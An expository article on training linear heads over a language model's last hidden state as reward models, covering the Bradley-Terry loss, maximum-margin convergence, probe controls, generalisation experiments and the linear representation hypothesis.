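# Linear probes on a language model's last hidden state as reward models: when a linear head suffices

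## What is a reward model, and what does its linear head read?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers of language models use one when people can recognise a good answer but the developers cannot write down a rule for what makes it good. People compare answers, and the developers train the reward model to predict those choices, then use its score in place of further human judgment. They can use the score to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model that writes them. Such training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

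The most common kind of reward model is a language model with a new last layer, called the linear head. The head has one weight for each number in the network's last hidden state, which is a vector. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get a score. Developers usually train the head together with the billions of weights beneath it, which may often be more than the task needs. A network that has learned to continue proofs, polite letters and Python programs may already compute most of the information needed to judge an answer, so training only the few thousand weights in the head could be enough. Whether it is may well depend on whether the score should measure correctness, format, style or how much people like the answer.

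### From text to the last hidden state

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts, described in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Self-attention mixes information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. The architecture fixes d. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, lists d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, and 12,288 for GPT-3.

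Models that generate text use causal attention, so a token's vector can take in information only from that token and earlier ones. Without this restriction, the model could look up the token it is learning to predict. Take the two answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" to the same question. Their hidden states are identical at every layer up to and including the word "is", so a score taken there would be the same for the right and wrong answers. Only the final token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt and the whole answer. *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which scores several answers in one pass, therefore uses the hidden state at each answer's last token as a summary of the entire answer.

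The final token is often a special end-of-sequence marker that is the same for every answer, so any information about the answer's content in its hidden state must have come through attention.

That the final token can draw on everything does not mean that it does. Its last hidden state, the one after the top layer, already has a job in an ordinary language model, which is to predict the next token. Training for that job gives the network no direct reason to keep a verdict there on whether the answer was true or well put, unless such a verdict happens to help with the prediction. (Lower layers and other tokens are also candidates for the head's input.)

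### One row in place of a whole vocabulary

A language model also computes its next-token scores linearly from the last hidden state. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a backbone, which produces the hidden state h, and an output matrix U, which has one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token v is U_v·h, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, U has about 131 million weights.

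A reward model drops U and puts a single row w in its place:

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and h(x, y) is the last hidden state after the network has processed both. Some versions add a constant b, the bias. Every nonlinear step, including the normalisation that usually precedes the head, happens in the backbone. The head measures how far h extends along the direction of w, so a change in h at right angles to w doesn't affect the reward. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds a toolkit for analysing reward models around this fact. One of the models it studies, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, has 32 layers and a d of 4,096, and its final step is the dot product of w and h.

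A language model already uses a linear readout from its last hidden state to predict the next token, and some reward models reuse it. Razin and colleagues describe reward models that prompt a language model to judge whether an answer is good and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are a linear head on the last hidden state h, equal to (U_Yes − U_No)·h, where U_Yes and U_No are the output matrix's weight vectors for the two tokens.

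One could apply w at every token, but the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, applies the training loss only to the final token's output and discards the rest. The discarded outputs are not usable as rewards for partial answers. In the reward models that *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) examines, they are almost always negative, whatever the answer.

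### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data usually consist of triples: a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that someone preferred, and an answer y⁻ that this person rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, gives each item a score and makes the probability of winning proportional to e raised to that score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes through the algebra. The probability that y⁺ wins is e^r(x, y⁺) divided by the sum of e^r(x, y⁺) and e^r(x, y⁻), and dividing top and bottom by e^r(x, y⁺) leaves

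P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Maximum likelihood then yields the Bradley-Terry loss, the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the two answers score equally. It falls to 0.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 higher and rises to 3.05 when it scores 3 lower. The gradient for each pair carries the factor 1 − σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely change it; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens this to a built-in search for hard examples. With a linear head, the score difference is w·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the last hidden states for the two answers. Liu and colleagues point out that if the backbone stays fixed,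 fitting w is therefore ordinary logistic regression on differences of hidden states.

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to every reward therefore leaves each difference, each predicted probability and the loss unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ by such an f(x). The general theory of paired comparisons gives the same result. It can be pictured as a graph with a dot for every answer and a line between any two answers that someone compared. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), comparisons can determine all scores up to one common constant provided that the lines connect all the dots. Preference data only compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has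 a separate group of dots and its own free constant.

A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, which to some degree links the scores of groups of answers that were never compared with each other, but the labels don't necessarily determine how those groups rank against each other. In a linear head, the bias b cancels when one score in a pair is subtracted from the other, and so does the contribution of any direction of w along which the two hidden states are equal in every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if annotators compared poems only with poems and code only with code, there is no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The scores still look as if they were on one scale, because the trained model scores each answer by itself.

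### Three ways to measure a score

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, so a head that gives every answer the same score gets 50%. The free constants don't affect pairwise accuracy, because both answers in a pair share a prompt.

When each answer is labeled individually, such as correct or incorrect, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. When the examples come from many prompts, the constant offset in each prompt's scores affects the AUROC. Suppose the correct answer scores 5 and the incorrect one 4 on one question, and they score 1 and 0 on another. Pairwise accuracy within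 questions is 100%, but the AUROC over both questions is 0.75 because the correct answer with score 1 falls below the incorrect one with score 4. A low pooled AUROC is therefore weak evidence against a head trained only on pairs within prompts, unless someone plans to apply a fixed cut-off to its scores.

Best-of-N tests a reward model by using its scores to choose answers. One samples N answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and checks how good the kept answers are. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that uses the same selection, fine-tuning the language model on its own highest-scoring answers. Because all N answers share a prompt, adding a constant to every score for that prompt again doesn't change the result. But best-of-N is more sensitive to single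 errors than pairwise accuracy is, because one badly overrated answer among the N can be the one kept.

### Where the design came from

The design goes back to OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team wanted to train GPT-2 on tasks that only human judgment defines, such as summarising a text or continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In early trials people could not give consistent fine-grained ratings, so the team asked them to choose the best of four answers. The loss was the four-way version of Bradley-Terry, which reduces to the formula above when there are two answers.

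"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" started its reward model from the language model, a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, 36 layers and a hidden size of 1,280, because the reward model had to understand language. The reward began as a linear function of the last hidden state, with 1,280 random weights. The researchers then trained the network for one pass through the human choices and set the scale of the scores by normalising them to mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's answers. On the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the resulting language model to the original 86% of the time.

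The labels were still noisy. On four-way comparisons for sentiment and for one of the summarisation tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Such disagreement limits the accuracy of any reward model, however large its trainable part.

This recipe trained every weight in the network, so the good result could come from a better linear head w, from hidden states that training changed so that w could predict reward from them, or from both. We can't tell which from the final accuracy.

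### Three arrangements that share one formula

Reward models with the formula w·h differ in what training changes, and people speak of "a linear head" in all of these cases.

Developers most often train the head and backbone together, as Ziegler and colleagues did. *CRISP* (2026), for example, puts a randomly initialised linear head on the last hidden state of two Qwen3 models and fine-tunes everything on preference pairs. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method that uses less compute, training low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices added to the network's own) instead of fine-tuning the full network. Both methods are joint training because they change the hidden state the network produces for a given answer. If the trained model predicts preferences well, that shows a network of this size can learn them, but it is little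 evidence of what the hidden states contained before training.

One can instead freeze a general language model, either a pretrained one or a chat model, and train only the head, which is then a linear probe in the strict sense. If the probe does well on held-out answers, the hidden states already contained the property it scores, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *OR Else* (2026) used a similar setup, training a small network on the last hidden state of a frozen Llama-3.2-1B with 8,000 preference pairs. Its pairwise accuracy was only 60–61%, even on its training data. The network was nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 512 units, so the limits of a linear head can hardly explain the poor fit. But this was one small model with weights compressed to 4 bits and texts cut off at 512 tokens, so the result supports few conclusions about frozen backbones in general.

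The remaining arrangement also freezes the backbone, but takes it from a model already tuned for judging. Wang and colleagues took an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with a Llama-3 8B backbone, saved its last hidden states, and used plain linear regression on a CPU to fit a linear layer to ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A separate nonlinear network then weights the 19 scores according to the prompt, so the complete system is more than a linear head. Earlier preference training had already shaped the vectors that the linear layer reads, which is why *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls such a vector a "preference representation". When a head of this kind scores well, the result is partly due to that earlier training, and is not evidence that a general model would have worked equally well.

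Whether a linear head suffices is a question about the two arrangements with a frozen backbone, on a general model and on a tuned judge. Joint training is the standard against which to measure them. The difference in size is large, as a model with d = 4,096 shows:

| What one trains | Trainable weights |
|---|---|
| One linear head | 4,096, or 4,097 with a bias |
| 19 linear heads, as in Wang and colleagues | 77,824 without biases |
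| A head with one hidden layer of 512 units, as in *OR Else* | about 2.1 million |
| A rank-16 adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 131,072 |
| The whole backbone of a typical model of this width | roughly 7 to 8 billion |

The backbone has nearly two million weights for each weight in the linear head, but the head's 4,096 weights are still a lot relative to the size of many preference datasets. If a training set has at most 4,096 pairs and their difference vectors are linearly independent, a linear head can order every pair correctly, even if the labels are random.

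## How is a linear reward probe trained, and what does it learn?

A linear probe is cheap to train because the frozen backbone has to process each answer only once. After that, one can refit the head as often as one likes on the stored vectors. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the prompts into training, validation and test sets, keeping all answers to a prompt in the same set.
2. Put each prompt and answer into the format the model expects, run the frozen model over the text once, and store the last hidden state.
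3. Standardise the stored vectors: for each of the d entries, subtract its mean over the training answers and divide by its standard deviation over them.
4. Fit w on the training set several times, each time with a different penalty on large weights.
5. Keep the w that does best on the validation prompts, and measure its accuracy once on the test prompts.

With d = 4,096 and two bytes per number, the hidden states for 10,000 pairs (20,000 answers) take up about 164 megabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. Software usually processes answers in batches and fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens, so the vector in the last position may belong to padding. *OR Else* therefore reads the hidden state at the last non-padding token. If the probe was trained on standardised hidden states, dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its entry gives a head that works on the raw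 ones, with scores that differ only by a constant.

Splitting the training and test data by prompt matters because many datasets have more than two answers per prompt. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs. With a random split of the pairs, an answer that won a training comparison could reappear in a test pair, and a head that had only memorised that answer's hidden state would seem to identify good answers.

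### Three ways to fit the weights

The choice of fit depends mostly on the labels. If each answer has its own label, such as correct or incorrect, one can use ordinary logistic regression, which minimises the average of −log σ(z(w·h + b)) with z = 1 for correct answers and z = −1 for incorrect ones. If the labels are ratings, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared length of w) has a solution in closed form:

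w = (HᵀH + nλI)⁻¹Hᵀz

Here H has one row for each of the n standardised hidden states, z holds the ratings minus their mean, λ is the penalty strength, and I is the identity matrix.

If the labels are comparisons, training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference vectors δ = h⁺ − h⁻, one for each pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this version to Springall (1973), who made each competitor's score a linear function of known features. It also explains why reward models need features. Estimating a separate score for each of N answers takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but a typical preference dataset has only N/2, because each answer appears in one comparison. A head on the hidden state avoids this problem because every comparison helps to estimate the same few thousand weights, and it can score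 answers that appear in no comparison.

The remaining way to fit the probe needs no optimisation. It sets w to the mean hidden state of the preferred answers minus the mean hidden state of the rejected answers. For paired data, this equals the mean of the difference vectors.

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry loss isn't essential, since a reward model used to pick answers only has to rank them correctly. They propose instead an ordinary classifier trained on individual answers, and support it with more than 12,000 training runs on six language models and two datasets. But if most answers to easy questions are correct and most answers to hard ones are wrong, the classifier can lower its loss by recognising easy questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. A probe trained on difference vectors gains little from recognising easy questions, because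 the subtraction removes whatever the two hidden states have in common.

### One minimum, and what it is made of

With a penalty, the Bradley-Terry loss for n pairs is

L(w) = (1/n) Σ −log σ(w·δᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Let pᵢ = 1 − σ(w·δᵢ), the factor that scales each pair's gradient. It is the probability that the head itself gives to the wrong order of pair i. The gradient of the loss is

∇L(w) = −(1/n) Σ pᵢδᵢ + λw.

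Differentiating again gives the curvature of the loss along any direction v:

(1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·δᵢ)² + λ‖v‖².

No term in the sum is negative, and the penalty term is positive for every nonzero v. The loss is therefore strictly convex and has exactly one minimum, so any sound solver reaches the same w from any starting point. Training the backbone as well removes these guarantees.

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means that

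w = (1/λ) · (1/n) Σ pᵢδᵢ.

Up to the factor 1/λ, the trained head is an average of the difference vectors, each weighted by how badly the head still orders its pair. The equation doesn't give w directly, because the weights pᵢ depend on w. Pairs that the head confidently orders as labelled contribute almost nothing. Mislabelled pairs contribute a lot, because a head that orders the answers correctly will disagree with the label, and pᵢ will be close to 1. This is a reason not to make the penalty too weak when the labels are as noisy as human preferences.

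Because w is a sum of difference vectors, it has no component in any direction along which the training pairs never differed. If no training pair contrasted a valid proof with an invalid one, the head can learn about validity only from other pairs that happen to differ along some of the same directions as valid and invalid proofs.

The strength of the penalty determines how much each pair influences w. A very strong penalty keeps w close to zero, so every pᵢ is close to 0.5 and w points along the mean of the difference vectors, which is also the direction of the difference of class means. As the penalty weakens, the pairs that are hardest to order increasingly determine the direction of w.

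### An example with two features

Suppose the hidden state had only two entries, the answer's correctness and its length, and there were two training pairs. In the first, the preferred answer is more correct by 1 and longer by 2, so δ₁ = (1, 2). In the second, it is more correct by 1 and shorter by 1, so δ₂ = (1, −1).

We can run gradient descent on the mean loss, with no penalty, from w = (0, 0) with step size 1. Both pairs start as ties, so both pᵢ are 0.5 and the first step moves w to half the mean difference vector, (0.5, 0.25). The head now orders the first pair with a margin of 1 and the second with a margin of 0.25. The weights pᵢ become 0.27 and 0.44, and the second step moves w to about (0.85, 0.30). The head still rewards length, so it scores an incorrect answer above a correct one that is shorter by 3, because 0.85 − 3 × 0.30 is slightly below zero.

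Further steps correct this. The pair with the shorter preferred answer has the smaller margin, so it contributes a larger gradient. As a result, the weight on length stops growing while the weight on correctness continues to rise. In the limit, w points along (1, 0), and length has no influence.

This limit is an instance of a general theorem. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied the case in which some w orders every training pair correctly. The unpenalised loss then has no minimum, because scaling up such a w always lowers it. They proved that under gradient descent with a small enough step size, w grows without bound but its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest w that satisfies w·δᵢ ≥ 1 for every pair. This happens because each pair's contribution to the gradient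 shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so eventually almost all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest margins. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, compares this with minimum-norm solutions in linear regression, since in both cases the training method picks one of infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly.

If the second pair's preferred answer is instead longer by 1, then δ₂ = (1, 1). The maximum-margin direction becomes (1, 1), and the head rewards a unit of length as much as a unit of correctness. The preferred answer is longer in both training pairs, so the data provide no evidence against rewarding length. The table gives the weight on length divided by the weight on correctness.

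| Fit | Pairs (1, 2) and (1, −1) | Pairs (1, 2) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means, or one gradient step | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Two gradient steps | 0.35 | 1.46 |
| Limit of gradient descent | 0 | 1 |

Both features were linearly decodable throughout, and every head in the table orders both of its training pairs correctly. Whether a head measured correctness depended on its training pairs, especially on whether the better answer was shorter in at least one of them.

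The maximum-margin direction also depends on the units. Measuring length in units half as large would change the second set of pairs to (1, 4) and (1, 2), and the maximum-margin direction to (1, 2). In the original units, length would then count four times as much as correctness. Standardising the hidden states at least prevents arbitrary differences in scale from determining which features the head relies on.

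In practice few heads get near the limit. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the direction's distance from its limit typically shrinks only as 1/log t. In the first example, the weight on length settles at about 0.23 while the weight on correctness grows like log t. Length still has about 3% of the weight of correctness after a thousand steps, and about 1.7% after a million. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent, and Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, has a different limit. A penalty that shrinks towards zero also leads to the maximum-margin direction, but a fixed penalty generally doesn't. So when an unpenalised probe can fit its data perfectly, the result depends on the optimiser and on when training stopped. A fixed penalty makes the result reproducible, and the choice of penalty can be checked on the validation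 prompts.

### Why training accuracy proves little

The maximum-margin theorem applies only if some weight vector w orders every training pair correctly. Such a vector very likely exists when there are far fewer pairs than dimensions, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 says how far this goes. Take n difference vectors in d dimensions, such that any d of them are linearly independent, and decide by coin toss which answer in each pair counts as preferred. The probability that some linear head orders all n pairs as the coin decided is

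(1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n − 1. This is also the probability of getting at most d − 1 tails in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For n up to d it is 1, and for n = 2d it is exactly one half.

A head with d = 4,096 therefore has a 50% chance of fitting random labels on 8,192 pairs. The chance drops sharply around that point, from about 98% for 8,000 pairs to about 1% for 8,400. Many preference datasets for a single property are smaller than this, so a head could reach 100% training accuracy on them even if the labels were random. Real hidden states may well lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions, which would lower the 50% point. Keeping only the 100 directions in which the hidden states vary most lowers it to 200 pairs.

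Low training accuracy isn't conclusive either. The small network in *OR Else* fitted even its own training pairs poorly, although with about a million trainable weights it probably could have memorised most of them. But it trained for just three passes through the data, with dropout (randomly switching off some units at each step), so the poor fit may be due as much to the training as to the hidden states.

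### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The basic safeguard against memorised labels is to measure accuracy on new prompts. To check the whole procedure, one can randomly reassign the preferred and rejected labels within each training pair and refit the probe with the same penalty. The refitted probe's training accuracy shows how much it can memorise. Its accuracy on test prompts with the true labels should average close to 50% over several shuffles. A clear departure from that average suggests a leak between the training and test sets or a mistake in the code.

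Shuffling can't show whether the head has learned a shortcut that also works on the test prompts. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control with random labels that a probe can still predict in new text. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by identifying the word and using the tag it learned for that word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

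A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high score on parts of speech is weaker evidence that ELMo represents them in an accessible form. Dropout did not reliably raise the selectivity of nonlinear probes, but a penalty on the weights, a smaller hidden layer or less training data could, with little loss of accuracy at the right settings. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

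High selectivity is probably weaker evidence that the representation encodes the property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests, because selectivity depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can tell words apart in a given layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. When it replaced the trained language model with a randomly initialised one, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially, which shows that this accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

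The dispute is still open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most probes of language models still learn from task labels, so it is unclear whether a good score reflects the model's abilities or what the probe learned from the labels. This matters less for a reward model than for a study of what networks represent, because a reward model is useful as long as it scores new answers correctly, whether the backbone already represented quality or the head learned to construct it from the labels. It matters more whether the head relies on a feature that stops predicting quality when the answers change, as length would in the second version of the example. Split-by-prompt accuracy can't reveal this if the test pairs have the same bias as the training pairs. Detecting it requires comparing the head with a baseline that uses only surface features, or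 testing the head on answers that differ from the training answers in a known way.

### Does a linear head generalise better than the model's own probabilities?

Razin and colleagues ran tests of the latter kind, and their theory assumes a frozen backbone. They compared reward models that have a linear head with implicit reward models, which have no head. In an implicit reward model, the score comes from the probability that a language model π gives to the answer:

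r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is the model before training and β is a positive constant. An answer gets a high reward if training has made it more probable. Rafailov and colleagues' method, Direct Preference Optimization, trains this reward implicitly. Both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and use the same pairs and loss, so comparing them shows what difference the linear head makes.

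In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both linear-head and implicit reward models on three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were about equally accurate on test data like the training data, with the linear head ahead in 52% of experiments. Under distribution shift, the linear head was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit models' accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

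An implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them, contrary to a popular explanation that implicit models have the harder task because they must learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every vertex once. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. After training on 1,000 pairs, an implicit model based on Pythia-1B distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the linear-head model, but it generated no valid cycles.

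Their own explanation starts from a single training step. If the backbone is frozen, one step of size η on a training pair changes the linear head's reward for some other answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η · p · h(x̄, ȳ)·(h⁺ − h⁻),

where p is again the probability that the head gives to the wrong order. The reward rises if the new answer's hidden state has a larger dot product with the preferred answer's hidden state than with the rejected one's. The words of the answers play no role except through the hidden states. If the backbone gives "certainly" and "sure" similar hidden states, a training step that raises the reward of one will raise that of the other.

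For an implicit model, the change is a sum over all pairs of a token in the new answer and a token in a training answer. Each term is a dot product of hidden states times a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are identical, but it can be negative when they differ. Different tokens tend to have a negative coefficient when each would have been likely in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms. For example, making "sure" more probable can make "certainly" less probable, so training on one can lower the reward of the other.

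A theorem establishes this contrast in a simplified setting where the backbone is frozen, every answer is a single token, no test answer occurs as an answer in training, both kinds of model can fit the training set perfectly, and the step size is small enough. Both kinds then reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs. The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% because training never changes the difference between the rewards of two unseen tokens, so every test pair remains a tie. It follows from the result of Soudry and colleagues that the linear head, after enough steps, correctly orders at least the test pairs that the maximum-margin direction does.

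The guarantee for the linear head depends on how well that direction separates better answers from worse ones. In the second version of the two-feature example, the maximum-margin direction was (1, 1), so the theorem doesn't cover a test pair whose better answer is much shorter. The theorem shows that a linear head can apply what it has learned to new words, but the head may still have learned the wrong thing.

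### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

The first experiment with real models used a setup close to the theorem's. Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". They trained linear-head and implicit reward models, based on four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to prefer agreement. They then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Both kinds ordered all the original answers correctly. On paraphrases, the linear-head models were still right every time, while the implicit models' accuracy was 0.022 on training prompts and 0.019 on test prompts. This is far below chance and means the implicit models almost always preferred disagreement when the wording changed,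 as the analysis of synonyms would suggest.

They then used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two training sets. One had 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat answers with preference labels, and the other had 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contrasts solutions to math problems. The test sets included paraphrases and translations of UltraFeedback answers, and math and code pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. The figures are pairwise accuracies, averaged over models and three random seeds.

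| Training set | Test set | Linear head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
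| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

All these models had fitted their training pairs almost perfectly, with average accuracies above 99.3%. After training on chat, the linear head was better on chat answers in every form, but its lead was smaller on translations, and its accuracy fell by 6.5 points when the answers were reworded. In ordinary chat data, the hidden state evidently doesn't separate meaning from wording as cleanly as in the experiment on agreement. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the head read the average of the answer's hidden states instead of the last one, and the gap between the two kinds of model remained, so it isn't due to the choice of token. Reward models that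 use the probability of "Yes" behaved much like those with a linear head.

A linear head does not always generalise better than an implicit reward model when the subject changes. After training on chat, the linear head was barely better than chance on RewardBench mathematics, while the implicit models reached 73.7%. The implicit models were also ahead on code after training on either chat or mathematics. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Implicit models are probably not just better at judging mathematics, since they did much worse on the same test pairs after training on mathematics than after training on chat.

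These experiments are less direct evidence about linear probes than the theory is. The theory assumes a frozen backbone, but the researchers updated every weight in all the trained models, so the hidden states could adapt to the task. They argue that the match between theory and results shows that the mechanism still holds when every weight is trained. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us what accuracy a frozen backbone would have reached. For the agreement task, they also computed the maximum-margin direction from the hidden states of the language models before reward training and tested it on the paraphrased pairs. It ordered all of them correctly for the chat models and about 97% for the base models, which had only learned to predict text. A frozen backbone was therefore enough for this task, though telling "yes" from "no" in short fixed phrases is easier than judging most answers.

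The formula for w helps explain a probe's failures when the subject changes. If the probe is trained on chat pairs, w is a weighted sum of the hidden-state differences between chat answers. The probe can then rank a good proof above a bad one only to the extent that their hidden states differ in the same direction as those of good and bad chat answers.

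## What does the linear representation hypothesis promise, and what does it leave open?

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual reason to hope that a head trained on chat answers will also rank proofs. Informally, it is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their hidden states. The idea became popular with word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. In some embeddings, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is close to the difference between those for "woman" and "man", as if one direction represented gender.

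Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of this work assumes the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify linear probes and similar tools. This is risky because people mean different things by the hypothesis, and evidence for one version need not support another.

### Four claims under one name

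| Claim | What it says | Does a linear reward head need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A linear head can predict the concept from the hidden state | Yes |
| One direction | Changing only this concept always moves the hidden state in the same direction | No, but it helps the head to work in new contexts |
| Intervention | Adding a certain vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the model's output | No |
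| Scope | All concepts that the network uses are directions (strong version), or some are (weak version) | No, only the concept it scores has to be decodable |

A linear head can decode a concept even when changes in that concept don't all shift the hidden state in the same direction. In the earlier example with correctness and length, the two training pairs had the differences (1, 2) and (1, −1). The head w = (1, 0) orders both pairs correctly, although the differences point in very different directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction for image models, where linear probes often separate the values of a concept even though there may be no consistent direction from one value to another.

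The strong version is false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the "some" features. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should name the model, the location in the network, the feature, the data, a measure of error and a tolerance. The claim is true if some linear map from the hidden states at that location predicts the feature on those data within the tolerance.

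Each of these details can change the result. GloVe, a set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. A claim about a reward would have to be equally specific, for example that a linear head on the last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B correctly orders at least 90% of the answer pairs in a particular mathematics dataset.

### A formal version for pairs of words

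*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) connects the first three claims mathematically. It defines a concept by pairs of next words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or the French "roi" and "reine" for gender. As with "Yes" and "No", the log-odds between the words in any single pair are linear in the last hidden state h by construction. For "queen" against "king", they are (U_queen − U_king)·h, where U_v is the output matrix's weight vector for token v.

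The substantive assumption is that all pairs for a concept have parallel differences, so that U_queen − U_king points the same way as U_woman − U_man. If this holds, a single direction u gives the log-odds of every pair as u·h, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. This links the second claim to the first.

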